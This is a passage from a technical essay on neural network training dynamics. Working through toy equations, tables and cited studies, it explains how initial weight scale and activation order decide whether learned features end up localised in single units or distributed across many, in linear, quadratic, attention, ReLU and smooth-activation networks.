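Here $\Sigma_{yZ}$ is the average of $yZ(x)$ over the training examples. Each right-hand side contains a product of two weights, instead of the single weight in the linear network's equations. Doubling all of a unit's weights therefore makes them grow four times as fast.

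The simplest equation with this property is $\dot v=v^2$. Dividing both sides by $v^2$ shows that $1/v$ falls at a constant rate of one, so

$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

This solution diverges at the finite time $1/v(0)$. In a real network, growth levels off before then because the error shrinks. Suppose three units start at 0.010, 0.008 and 0.005, so their reciprocals are 100, 125 and 200. At $t=99$, the reciprocals have fallen to 1, 26 and 101, so the first unit has reached 1 while the other two are at about 0.038 and 0.0099.

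| Starting value | Under $\dot v=v^2$, when the first unit reaches 1 | Under $\dot v=v$, when the first unit reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Under $\dot v=v^2$, the differences between units in $1/v$ stay constant as the units grow, and smaller initial weights make these differences larger. Exponential growth instead preserves the ratios between units.

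Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general growth law for two-layer networks whose units output zero when their weights are zero. If $\|\theta\|$ is the combined size of a small unit's incoming and outgoing weights, then

$$\frac{d\|\theta\|}{dt}=\kappa\,\|\theta\|^{\kappa-1}\,\mathcal U .$$

The utility $\mathcal U$ measures how well the unit's output, with its weights rescaled to length one, correlates with the network's remaining error. The exponent $\kappa$ is the number of weights multiplied together in that output, which is two for a linear neuron and three for a quadratic one. At constant utility, the time to reach size one is proportional to $\ln(1/\|\theta(0)\|)$ for $\kappa=2$ and to $1/\|\theta(0)\|-1$ for $\kappa=3$. Halving the starting size from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the first expression from 4.6 to 5.3 and the second from 99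 to 199.

The law also shows that the unit with the largest initial weights need not grow first. Utility depends on direction, so a smaller unit that already points in a useful direction can overtake a larger one.

### Proposition 5

Proposition 5 of Zhang and colleagues applies this reasoning to the full early equations, in which each unit has a vector of incoming weights. It assumes that $\Sigma_{yZ}$ is symmetric with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that the initial weights are independent Gaussian draws of size $\varepsilon$. With probability one, when one unit's weights reach order one, the weights of all the other units are still of order $\varepsilon$. In Theorem 4, by contrast, the size of the lagging directions depended on the singular values of the data.

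The derivation follows one unit at a time, since small units do not affect each other. Let $r_k$ and $s_k$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{yZ}$, and let $a_k=r_k\cdot u/\sqrt2$ be the unit's component along $r_k$. After a rescaling of time by a factor of two, the equations are

$$\dot v=\sum_k s_k a_k^2,\qquad \dot a_k=s_k\,v\,a_k .$$

The terms $v^2$ and $\sum_k a_k^2$ both change at the rate $2v\sum_k s_ka_k^2$, so their difference keeps its initial value. The incoming and outgoing weights therefore have to grow together.

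The growth of every component depends on the same $v$. Dividing one component's equation by another's gives a fixed relation between them. If $\pi=a_m(t)/a_m(0)$ is the factor by which some chosen component $m$ has grown, then

$$a_k(t)=a_k(0)\,\pi^{\,s_k/s_m}.$$

The single number $\pi$ therefore determines all the components, and the conserved quantity then determines $v$ up to its sign:

$$v^2=v(0)^2+\sum_k a_k(0)^2\big(\pi^{2s_k/s_m}-1\big),\qquad \dot\pi=s_m\,v\,\pi .$$

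This reduces the problem to one equation for $\pi$. Zhang and colleagues choose $m$ to be the most positive eigenvalue if $v(0)>0$ and the most negative if $v(0)<0$, so that $\pi$ grows. It reaches infinity at

$$t_\infty=\frac1{|s_m|}\int_1^\infty\frac{d\pi}{\pi\sqrt{v(0)^2+\sum_k a_k(0)^2\big(\pi^{2s_k/s_m}-1\big)}} .$$

The integral is finite because the square root eventually grows in proportion to $\pi$. Each unit's blow-up time depends on its own initial weights, and halving all those weights doubles the time. The blow-up times and the gaps between them are therefore of order $1/\varepsilon$. When the first unit has grown, every other unit is still a time of order $1/\varepsilon$ from blowing up, and Zhang and colleagues show that it has grown by at most a constant factor.

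The derivation assumes that $v$ keeps its initial sign, but a unit with a small positive $v(0)$ and large components along negative eigenvectors first crosses $v=0$ and then grows along a negative eigenvector. Its blow-up time should still be of order $1/\varepsilon$, so the sign change affects which direction the unit learns but not the separation between units.

The formula for $a_k(t)$ also shows that the data determine which direction grows, while the initial weights determine which unit grows first along it. By the time $\pi$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$, component $k$ has reached about $\varepsilon^{1-s_k/s_m}$, which is the law of Theorem 4 applied inside a single unit. If two eigenvalues are close, the first unit can carry a mixture of their directions for a while, and during that time it would be localised but not monosemantic.

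In Zhang and colleagues' quadratic example, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, so $\Sigma_{yZ}=4I$ and the data do not favour any direction. The first unit to grow keeps roughly the direction it started with. Proposition 5 does not cover this example, because both eigenvalues are positive, but the outcome was the same. Of ten units that started at about 0.005, one was large during the middle plateau and two were large at the end, while the rest stayed near zero. The first layer showed the same pattern when they added a linear layer on top.

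### Linear attention and its heads

Attention heads have this quadratic form because their key and query weights multiply each other. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained such heads on a regression task. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_n,y_n)$ with $y_n=w\cdot x_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$, and the model has to output $w\cdot x_q$. The vector $w$ differs in every prompt, so the model cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples.

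Ordinary attention passes its scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves this step out. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and one value weight $v_i$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{H}v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_n y_nx_n .$$

If $u_i$ stands for $k_i$ and $q_i$ together, the response is quadratic in $u_i$. With $\Lambda$ the covariance matrix of the inputs, the early equations are

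$$\dot v_i=k_i^\top\Lambda^2q_i,\qquad \dot k_i=v_i\Lambda^2q_i,\qquad \dot q_i=v_i\Lambda^2k_i .$$

The matrix that governs the growth of $k_i$ and $q_i$ has eigenvalues $\pm\lambda_d^2$, where the $\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$. This explains why Proposition 5 assumes eigenvalues of both signs. Once a head has lined up with an eigenvector $e_d$, so that $k=q=ve_d$, its growth follows

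$$\dot v=\lambda_d^2v^2-\lambda_d^3\Big(1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_d}{N}\Big)v^5 .$$

The first term alone gives the toy equation $\dot v=v^2$, up to a constant. The second term stops the growth once the head has fitted its direction.

In the main experiment, the inputs had four dimensions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the eigenvectors, each prompt held 31 examples, and the model had four heads. The loss fell in four abrupt drops. During each drop, the weights of one head grew and aligned with the next eigenvector, in descending order of variance. The theory has $2^4=16$ possible fixed points, one for each set of eigenvectors, and training visited only five. The predicted loss at each follows from a formula in the paper:

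| Heads that have grown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The simulated plateaus matched these levels well. In runs with different random initial weights, the levels were the same but the drops came at different times, and the timing of later drops varied more. In the theory, the plateau before eigenvector $d$ lasts about $1/(\lambda_d^2v)$, where $v$ is the value weight of the next head to grow at the start of the plateau. The timing varies because $v$ depends on the initial weights and on all the training up to that point.

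If we take the eigenvectors as the features, this is arrangement A, in which features and heads match one to one. This arrangement depends on keeping the key and query weights separate. Many theoretical papers merge them into a single matrix $U_i$ per head, so that the head computes $v_i\,\beta^\top U_ix_q$. This is linear in $U_i$, and the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained eight merged heads, the loss dropped only once. The heads' matrices ended up differing only in scale, so every head stored all four eigenvectors.

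With enough heads, the two versions can compute the same functions, and both converge to the same solution to the task. Changing only how the weights multiply one another switches the features from localised to distributed, which makes this the cleanest comparison I know of in this literature.

Real attention heads have several key-query pairs, which weakens the link between a feature being localised and a head being monosemantic. The $R$ pairs in a head share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, it speeds up the growth of the remaining pairs, so they learn the next eigenvectors with a brief plateau or none. With eight input dimensions, Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus for $R=1$, four for $R=2$ and two for $R=4$. A head with $R=4$ thus learns about four eigenvectors, so its mixing is up to four even though each feature still has a spread of about one.

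There is less evidence for softmax attention. In the same paper, softmax heads with separate keys and queries also showed several drops in the loss, and heads with merged keys and queries showed a single drop, but these experiments compare only loss curves. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) examines the weights of softmax heads trained on this task. Their key-query matrices are diagonal, and in a two-head model the two heads have opposite patterns. A diagonal matrix uses every input coordinate, which suggests that the two heads share the features rather than dividing them up.

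*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds two growth laws in one attention model with small initial weights of order $\varepsilon$. In the first stage, the weights outside the attention block condense onto a single direction within a time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The key and query weights meanwhile stay at order $\varepsilon$, because the linear term in their equations vanishes at zero.

Spectral gradient descent equalises the growth of the heads, so the largest one loses its advantage. Growth then resembles $\dot v=1$, and units that start at 0.010, 0.008 and 0.005 would reach 1 almost together. Dragutinović and colleagues find that the time to learn an eigenvector with variance $\lambda$ then scales as $\lambda^{-1/3}$ instead of $\lambda^{-2}$, so the learning times for variances of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 16.

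### Testing the two mechanisms side by side

If the data separate the timescales in linear networks and the initial weights separate them in attention, the two should respond differently to the same change. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks with three singular values that follow a power law, $s_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$, rescaled to add up to one. (For attention, these are the positive eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{yZ}$.)

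| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| Smaller exponent $\alpha$ | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values ($\alpha=0$) | only the initial plateau remains | later plateaus remain |
| Larger initial weights | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |

The first and third rows distinguish the mechanisms. Extra linear units grow along the same directions at the same rates, so adding them changes little. Each extra attention head is another draw from the same distribution of initial weights, so adding heads brings the largest draws closer together. With equal singular values, an attention model with 25 heads still learned in stages, unlike the linear network, because its heads started from different values. The 2025 study had explained neither the effect of extra heads nor the stages at equal eigenvalues,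 so these results support the theory.

The second row is less informative. In attention, the data still affect how long each head takes to learn, so a flatter power law shortens the plateaus there too.

Larger initial weights weaken both mechanisms, but over very different ranges. Zhang, Singh and colleagues varied the initial scale from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ in merged attention and from 0.02 to 0.8 in separate attention. At the largest scales, both loss curves fell smoothly from the start. The ranges differ because the first plateau grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the merged model and as $1/\varepsilon$ in the separate one. Starting the separate model at $10^{-6}$ instead of 0.005 would make its first plateau about 5,000 times longer.

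Learning in stages does not strictly require small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small perturbation. The loss fell at once, then went through the usual plateaus and drops. They conjecture that the initial weights' distance from the invariant manifolds of low effective width matters more than their size.

### Near-ties and very wide layers

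Proposition 5 holds in the limit of small initial weights. At any finite scale, two units can start too close together to separate. Under $\dot v=v^2$, if the first unit starts at 0.0100 and the second at 0.0099, their reciprocals differ by only 1.01, so the second is at 0.50 when the first reaches 1. If the second started at 0.0095 instead, it would be at 0.16. Roughly, two units separate if the relative gap between their starting values is much larger than the starting values themselves.

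Smaller initial weights therefore separate two units that start nearly equal more clearly. If both values are a hundred times smaller, at 0.000100 and 0.000099, the second unit has only reached 0.01 when the first has grown.

Near-ties become more common in wide layers. The table below applies the toy equation to the average largest and second-largest of $H$ Gaussian draws. The standard deviation is 0.01 at every width in the middle columns, while in the last column it shrinks as $1/\sqrt H$, starting from 0.01 at $H = 10$.

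| Units | Largest start | Second-largest start | Second unit when the first reaches 1 | The same with scaled starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0154 | 0.0100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.0251 | 0.0215 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.0324 | 0.0296 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

When the starting weights come from a fixed distribution, the separation worsens slowly with width. At 1,000 units, the learned feature has a spread of only about 2 in this toy calculation, compared with about 333 in a linear layer. With scaled starts, there is no clear loss of separation. Many initialisation schemes shrink the weights in this way, including the one that Zhang, Singh and colleagues used. As Zhang and colleagues note, the finding that extra heads shorten the plateaus holds for a fixed distribution. It may not carry over to scaled starts.

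Plain gradient flow does not later undo a near-tie between heads. For heads aligned with the same eigenvector, the remaining error multiplies all the growth rates by the same factor. The differences between the reciprocals of the heads' weights therefore stay constant even as growth levels off, and the feature remains split. A half-grown second head also has a sizeable value weight, so it learns the next eigenvector quickly and ends up storing parts of two features. This would explain the shorter later plateaus in wide attention layers.

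### Weight decay as a second force

Weight decay, a standard addition to training, penalises the sum of all squared weights and should push quadratic units further towards localised features. This prediction comes from the derivation below. The simulations above did not test it, because they did not include weight decay.

Suppose a unit's response has degree $p$ in its incoming weights, so that $\varphi(x;\alpha u)=\alpha^p\varphi(x;u)$ for positive $\alpha$. Multiplying all the unit's weights by $\alpha$ then multiplies its contribution to the output by $\alpha^{p+1}$ and its penalty by $\alpha^2$. Now replace the unit by $k$ copies that each supply $1/k$ of the contribution. Each copy needs weights that are smaller by a factor of $k^{1/(p+1)}$, so the total penalty changes by the factor

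$$k\cdot k^{-2/(p+1)}=k^{(p-1)/(p+1)} .$$

For $p=1$ the factor is 1, so the weight-decay penalty is the same for one unit as for many. For $p=2$ it is $k^{1/3}$, so the penalty for two copies is 26 per cent larger than for a single unit, and the penalty for a hundred copies is 4.6 times as large.

A result by Zhang, Singh and colleagues supports the quadratic case. They prove that when linear attention fits $m$ eigenvectors with the smallest possible weights, it uses exactly $m$ heads and leaves the others at zero. Gradient flow from small initial weights reaches the same arrangement without any penalty on weight size.

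Weight decay would also break ties. Take two heads aligned with the same eigenvector, with

$$\dot v_i=Gv_i^2-\mu v_i ,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the decay and $G$ the pull of the remaining error, which both heads share. If the heads are equal and at rest, then $Gv=\mu$. A small difference between them grows as $e^{\mu t}$, so one head eventually takes over the feature. For linear units the first term is $Gv_i$, the units rest at $G=\mu$, and a difference between them neither grows nor shrinks.

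The same equation implies that, early in training, a unit grows only if it starts above $\mu/G$. With $G=1$ and $\mu=0.007$, the units that start at 0.010 and 0.008 grow, and the one at 0.005 shrinks to zero. If all units start below the threshold, the network never learns. The initial weights therefore have to be small enough to separate the units but large enough to grow despite the decay.

### Pruning

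Zhang and colleagues point out that localised features make a network easier to prune. A silent unit contributes nothing, so deleting it requires no change to the other weights. If a unit's weights are instead a linear combination of other units' weights, deleting it changes the network's function unless one also corrects those units' outgoing weights.

If a layer of 50 units has learned one feature and stores it in a single quadratic unit, one can delete the other 49 with almost no effect on the layer's output. In a linear layer of the same size with Gaussian shares, each unit contributes in proportion to the square of its share, and deleting the weakest 44 per cent or so without correction removes about 5 per cent of the feature's strength. Both layers have an effective width of one, and with the right corrections one could reduce the linear layer to a single unit as well. Localisation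 makes the redundant units easy to find and safe to remove, but it does not make the function simpler.

At a plateau midway through training, the silent units of a quadratic network look as redundant as they do at the end. Deleting all of them would leave the loss unchanged at that moment, but would also remove the units about to learn the next feature.

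## ReLU and other activation functions: many units tuned to the same direction

A ReLU unit is linear where it is active and outputs zero elsewhere. While its weights are small, it grows like a linear unit, so a unit that starts ahead keeps the same relative lead. But because of the threshold, a unit learns only from the examples that activate it, so two units in the same layer can turn towards different directions.

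### Two examples and fifty units

Zhang and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units, with initial weights of about $10^{-6}$, on two inputs at right angles to each other, $x_1=(1,\,0.5)$ with target 1 and $x_2=(-1,\,2)$ with target $-1$. The loss dropped twice. On the plateau between the drops, the incoming weights that had grown lay on a single ray from the origin. After the second drop, they lay on two rays.

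The early equations show where the rays come from. While the network's output is negligible, gradient flow on the squared error gives

$$\dot v_i=D_i\cdot u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=v_i\,D_i,\qquad D_i=\tfrac12\sum_{k:\;u_i\cdot x_k>0}y_k\,x_k .$$

The sum runs over the examples that currently activate unit $i$, which leaves four cases.

| Inputs that activate the unit | $D_i$ | Length of $D_i$ | If $v_i>0$ | If $v_i<0$ |
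|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.56 | turns to $x_1$ | falls silent |
| $x_2$ only | (0.5, −1) | 1.12 | falls silent | turns to $x_2$ |
| both | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | loses $x_2$, then turns to $x_1$ | loses $x_1$, then turns to $x_2$ |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | stays silent | stays silent |

The last two columns assume that $v_i$ keeps its sign. If it starts small compared with the incoming weights, it can change sign first, and the unit then behaves as the other column describes. Either way, every unit that doesn't go silent ends up on the ray through $x_1$ or the ray through $x_2$. For independent Gaussian initial weights, on average 28 per cent of units end up on the first ray, 34 per cent on the second and 37.5 per cent silent. In a layer of 50, that is about 14, 17 and 19 units.

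Units on a ray grow as $e^{\|D\|t}$, and $D$ is twice as long for $x_2$ as for $x_1$, so the units on the ray for $x_2$ become large first. By the law for linear networks, $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, the units on the ray for $x_1$ have reached only about $10^{-3}$ by then. The mean squared error should fall from 1 to 0.5 when the network fits $x_2$, and to zero when it fits $x_1$.

Each target equals the first coordinate of its input, so one linear unit with incoming weights $(1,0)$ fits both examples. In a wide linear layer trained on the same data, every unit would end up responding to both inputs, whereas each unit in the ReLU layer responds to only one.

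### Turning first, growing later

Units line up before they grow because the two processes run on different clocks. If $\hat u_i$ is the direction of a unit's incoming weights, the equations above give

$$\dot{\hat u}_i=\frac{v_i}{\|u_i\|}\Big(D_i-(D_i\cdot\hat u_i)\,\hat u_i\Big).$$

The speed at which a unit turns depends on the ratio of its outgoing to incoming weights, which is of order one however small the weights are. Turning therefore takes a roughly fixed time, while growing takes a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If the initial weights are small enough, the units finish turning long before the loss begins to change.

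Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, gave the first account of this effect. In the notation used here, they consider the function

$$G(u)=\big\langle y\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\big\rangle$$

over all directions $u$ of length one. It measures how well the response of a unit pointing along $u$ correlates with the target. Units with positive outgoing weights climb towards a peak of $G$, and units with negative outgoing weights descend towards a trough. In the two-point example the peak is at $x_1$, with height 0.56, and the trough is at $x_2$, with depth 1.12.

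For a linear unit with one output, $G(u)=\langle yx\rangle\cdot u$ has one peak and one trough in opposite directions, so all units share a line. With a ReLU, $G$ can have several peaks and troughs, and each becomes a separate ray. Maennel and colleagues also found that the logarithm of a unit's size grows in proportion to the length of its $D$, so rays with longer $D$ become important earlier. Zhang and colleagues named this separation between directions seven years later.

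Their Theorem 1 follows from the small number of rays. In the limit of tiny initial weights, the network can end up computing only one of finitely many functions. The data determine which functions these are, and adding units doesn't add more. When they trained 200 hidden neurons on five points with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the network usually learned the zigzag that joins the points with straight lines.

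Too few rays can also make training fail. If all the inputs lie inside the unit ball, all the targets are positive and each unit has a bias, the units can turn in only one direction. In the strict limit, the whole network can then compute only what a single neuron could. Maennel and colleagues point out that with realistic small weights, some units still point elsewhere when the loss starts to fall, and these can be recruited later. But this doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives an example with three data points in which gradient flow gets stuck at the least-squares linear fit, even with infinitely many neurons.

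### Many units per feature, one feature per unit

We can measure spread and mixing by taking the directions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the two features. Units on the same ray differ only in their starting shares, and a rough calculation gives a spread of about six or seven for each feature. This is less than the 17 expected in a linear layer of 50 units, because the active units are split between the two rays and the silent units carry neither feature. Every active unit has a mixing of one, since its component along the other input is still around $10^{-6}$.

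The features are therefore distributed, but each unit is monosemantic, as in arrangement B of the first section. Zhang and colleagues' example shows that features can be distributed without the units being polysemantic, although their remark conflates the two terms.

In ReLU networks, a feature is spread over many units for two reasons. There are many units and few rays, so many units align with each ray, and units on the same ray grow at the same relative rate, so their relative sizes stay fixed. Weight decay doesn't concentrate the feature, because the penalty is the same whether one ReLU unit or many represent it. The rotation symmetry that spreads features in linear networks cannot be the reason here, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately and breaks that symmetry.

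*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves both parts of this for a different task. The target is a linear function, $y=\beta\,\theta_\star\cdot x$ with Gaussian inputs, and both layers are trained by SGD on one example at a time. Two ReLU units can compute the target exactly, but only if one points along $\theta_\star$ and the other along $-\theta_\star$. With four or more units, infinitely many other exact solutions exist, in which pairs of units point elsewhere and their nonlinear parts cancel. The gradient is zero at all of these, so SGD would not move a network that started at one. From small initial weights, SGD nevertheless brings every unit close to $\theta_\star$ or $-\theta_\star$.

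Their argument uses an identity for Gaussian inputs to show that, averaged over the data, the target pulls a unit's incoming weights along $\theta_\star$ with a force that doesn't depend on the unit's current direction. The weights then grow as in a linear network, and each unit keeps a share that depends on its initial outgoing weight and on the initial component of its incoming weights towards its pole, $\theta_\star$ or $-\theta_\star$. Tsikouras and colleagues start all outgoing weights within 25 per cent of one another. When the inputs have many dimensions, random incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to $\theta_\star$, so the shares are almost equal and the spread should be about 95 per cent or more of the units at each pole. Training distributes the feature this way even though solutions with just one unit at each pole would fit the target equally well.

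Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their timescale account holds for ReLU networks, because the ReLU is piecewise linear. Proofs already exist for some kinds of data. For orthogonal inputs, which cover the two-point example, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) prove in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that one group of units aligns with a direction $D_+$ built from the examples with positive targets, and another with $-D_-$, built from those with negative targets. One group then grows until it has fitted its examples, while the rest of the network stays idle, and the other group follows. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) finds a similar split into a positive and a negative sub-network. For ReLU networks with more than two layers, extensions of these results "seem to be widely open", according to the survey *Compressive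 Sensing* (2026), although Zhang and colleagues did see one ray and then two in a simulation of the first layer of a three-layer ReLU network.

The proof by Boursier and colleagues also shows how much the word "monosemantic" depends on what one counts as a feature. With $n$ examples,

$$D_+=\frac1n\sum_{k:\;y_k>0}y_k\,x_k .$$

If three inputs share the target 1, every unit in the positive group responds equally to all three. These units are monosemantic if the feature is "has a positive target", but they mix three features if each input counts as a separate feature. This ambiguity does not arise in the two-point example, which has only one input for each target sign.

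### Condensation outside the toy example

In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) use "condensation" for the tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs. They find that the number of groups usually rises during training, which fits the picture of rays filling one after another. They also report condensation in networks much larger than the theory covers. In a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet photographs, the kernels of the last convolutional layer form clear groups, while those of the first layer do so much less.

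Condensation depends on the scale of the initial weights. In the two-layer theory that Xu and colleagues review, units condense in the limit of infinite width only if the product of the typical incoming and outgoing weights shrinks faster than $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of units. Standard initialisations divide the weights by the square root of the number of inputs to each layer. In a two-layer network with a fixed number of inputs, this gives a product of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is too large. The incoming weights then hardly move relative to their size, and no rays form. At ordinary widths, other factors can also cause condensation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does so without small initial weights, because the units left on at each step have to compensate for the missing ones.

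Dropout directly favours redundancy, even without a separation of timescales. The presence of many similar units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence for the timescale account, unless we also know how training began.

### Contexts, and units that serve several of them

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied a more structured task, in which ReLU units did come to mix features. The input names an object and one of three contexts, each with a one-hot code (a single 1 among zeros). The network must output the object's properties. One block of outputs is the same in every context, and each of three other blocks is required in only one context. A simple solution would give each context its own units.

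To find out what the network does instead, they replaced it with one that is easier to analyse. A ReLU unit's output equals its input sum multiplied by a gate, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the gates are known for every example, one can drop the ReLU and apply them from outside. All units with the same pattern of gates then form a pathway, and each pathway is a linear network that trains only on the examples for which its gate is open. The correlation that drives pathway $p$ is

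$$\Sigma_{yx}(p)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_p^n\,y^n(x^n)^\top ,$$

with $g_p^n$ the gate for example $n$. The singular values of this matrix set how fast the pathway learns, so the pathways compete in a race.

Such an equivalent network always exists, since every unit could have its own gate pattern, but it is informative only if a few pathways are enough. In a warm-up task, four points form an XOR pattern in two dimensions (opposite corners of a square share a label), while a third dimension separates the two classes by a margin of $2\Delta$. A gated network with two pathways can use the third dimension to separate the classes, and one with four pathways, one per point, can solve the XOR. Across the range of $\Delta$, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. Below $\Delta=\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$, that was the four-pathway network,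 so the ReLU network learned the nonlinear solution even though a linear boundary would have separated the classes.

In the context task, four pathways with gates held constant from the start of training reproduced the ReLU network's loss curve and outputs. One pathway is open in all three contexts and learns the average response. Each of the other three is open in two of the three contexts, and together they correct the errors the average leaves. No unit is specific to one context. Each context pathway also produces outputs that are wrong in some contexts, and the others cancel them.

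Jarvis and colleagues explain this by learning speed. Removing inputs or outputs from a linear pathway can never raise its largest singular value, so the pathway that uses all of them learns fastest. They then show that in a single layer of ReLU units, each unit's gate must either depend on the context alone or open for a single example. This left two candidates, in which each context pathway covers either one context or two. They compared these in simulations but did not prove which learns faster. The version with two contexts per pathway learned faster in the simulations and matched the ReLU network.

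Each context pathway was shared by more contexts when the network had more contexts to distinguish. With three, four and five contexts, there were as many context pathways as contexts ($C$), and each pathway was open in $C-1$ contexts. If we count contexts as features and weight each open context equally, the mixing in a context unit is two, three and four respectively.

A second hidden layer removes the restriction on gates, because its units can combine object and context, but the network kept the same strategy. Every unit in the first layer was active on every example, so that layer acted as a linear one. The second layer again had a common pathway and context pathways open in two contexts out of three. The timing varied over 100 runs because the context pathways did not always align with the same directions early in training. The match with the gated network was also looser.

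These results and the two-point example both fit a mechanism in which each unit turns toward the input direction that correlates most strongly with the target among the examples that activate it. The two points are at right angles and have opposite targets, so they share no structure and each unit ends up tuned to one of them. When several contexts overlap, the strongest correlation runs across them, and a unit that follows it is useful in several contexts. The timescale argument is about how widely a feature is spread across units, so it does not rule out this mixing. The context task was designed to have shared structure, so it can't be used to estimate how common mixing is elsewhere, although it is not unusual for tasks to share structure.

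### The lowest-order term

For activation functions that are smooth at zero, Zhang and colleagues propose a simple rule based on expanding the unit's response in powers of its incoming weights. When those weights are near zero, the lowest nonzero power dominates and determines how the unit grows, provided that the data correlate with that term. A linear term should make directions separate, and a quadratic or higher one should make units separate. They tested the rule on targets built from two units of the same kind as the network's own, with the following results (here $z=u\cdot x$).

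| Activation | Near zero | Order | Weights after the first drop in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| sine | $z-z^3/6$ | 1 | many units along one direction |
| tanh | $z-z^3/3$ | 1 | many units along one direction |
| $z\tanh z$ | $z^2-z^4/3$ | 2 | one large unit, the rest near zero |
| cubic | $z^3$ | 3 | one large unit, the rest near zero |

The last two networks later reached a solution with two large units. They were also smaller, with 10 units starting at about 0.005, while the sine and tanh networks had 50 units starting at about $10^{-6}$. Near-ties between units are rarer in a narrow layer, so these runs show localisation under conditions that favour it.

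For orders above two, the rule is again a conjecture based on the toy equation $\dot v=v^p$. With $p=3$, $1/v^2$ falls at a constant rate. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first unit's lead is larger than with $p=2$: when it reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.013, compared with 0.04 for $p=2$.

Earlier work on condensation used the same classification but made a different prediction. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) calls the order of the first non-vanishing term the multiplicity $p$. This order is one for tanh and for SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and two for $z\tanh z$. According to Xu and colleagues, experiments suggest that the incoming weights condense along at most $2p$ directions. In their own runs with 100 units, tanh gave one pair of opposite directions and $z\tanh z$ gave two pairs.

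Similar directions alone are not evidence that a feature is distributed. Xu and colleagues found many units condensing along two pairs of directions, but they measured the cosine between weight vectors, which ignores size, so a single unit can still be large while the rest stay near zero. In a quadratic layer, even small units turn towards the eigenvector of the data matrix with the most positive eigenvalue if their outgoing weights are positive, and towards the one with the most negative eigenvalue if their outgoing weights are negative. The sign of the incoming weights makes no difference, so each eigenvector gives a pair of opposite directions. Xu and colleagues also trained with Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so small units need not fall behind as they do under gradient flow.

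For sine and tanh, the rule predicts the early phase and nothing after it. The sine network shows what the early phase does to the features. Its target was $\sin(x_1)+\sin(2x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now the two coordinates of a Gaussian input. The correlation of the target with the input is

$$\langle yx\rangle=\big(e^{-1/2},\;2e^{-2}\big)\approx(0.61,\;0.27),$$

so all 50 units first line up about 24 degrees away from the first coordinate axis. If the two coordinates are the features, every unit carries both, with a mixing of about 1.4. At this stage the network is distributed and its units are somewhat polysemantic, even though the target was made from two units that each use one coordinate.

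In a ReLU or linear network, training would next approach a saddle of effective width one. Sine and tanh networks have no such saddle for units of unequal size on the same line, because doubling a unit's incoming weights does not double its response. When one tanh unit receives an input sum of 1, a unit half its size receives 0.5, and the slopes of tanh at those inputs are 0.42 and 0.79. The units' gradients are no longer in proportion, so the weights leave the line. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

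The features can still stay distributed. Xu and colleagues trained 1,000 tanh units to fit a single tanh function. At convergence, the units lay along one pair of opposite directions, and they clustered more tightly when the initial weights were smaller. Opposite directions count as the same feature here, because reversing all of a tanh unit's weights leaves its contribution unchanged. When the researchers trained 32 small tanh kernels on handwritten digits until the network classified every training image correctly, the kernels also gathered in two opposite directions. The timescale theory explains neither outcome, because it no longer applies that late in training.

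The sigmoid has order zero. Its response near zero is $\tfrac12+z/4$, so a unit produces output before it has learned anything about the input. Zhang and colleagues simulated a sigmoid network with 50 units but did not discuss its weights. The equations suggest that the constant term makes the units nearly identical. It raises every outgoing weight at the same rate until the network outputs the average target. In their task this average is 1, so the outgoing weights reach about 0.04. The random differences between units are still around $10^{-6}$ at that point, so every unit's incoming weights then receive almost the same updates. The first input direction should therefore end up in 50 near-copies, with a spread close to 50.

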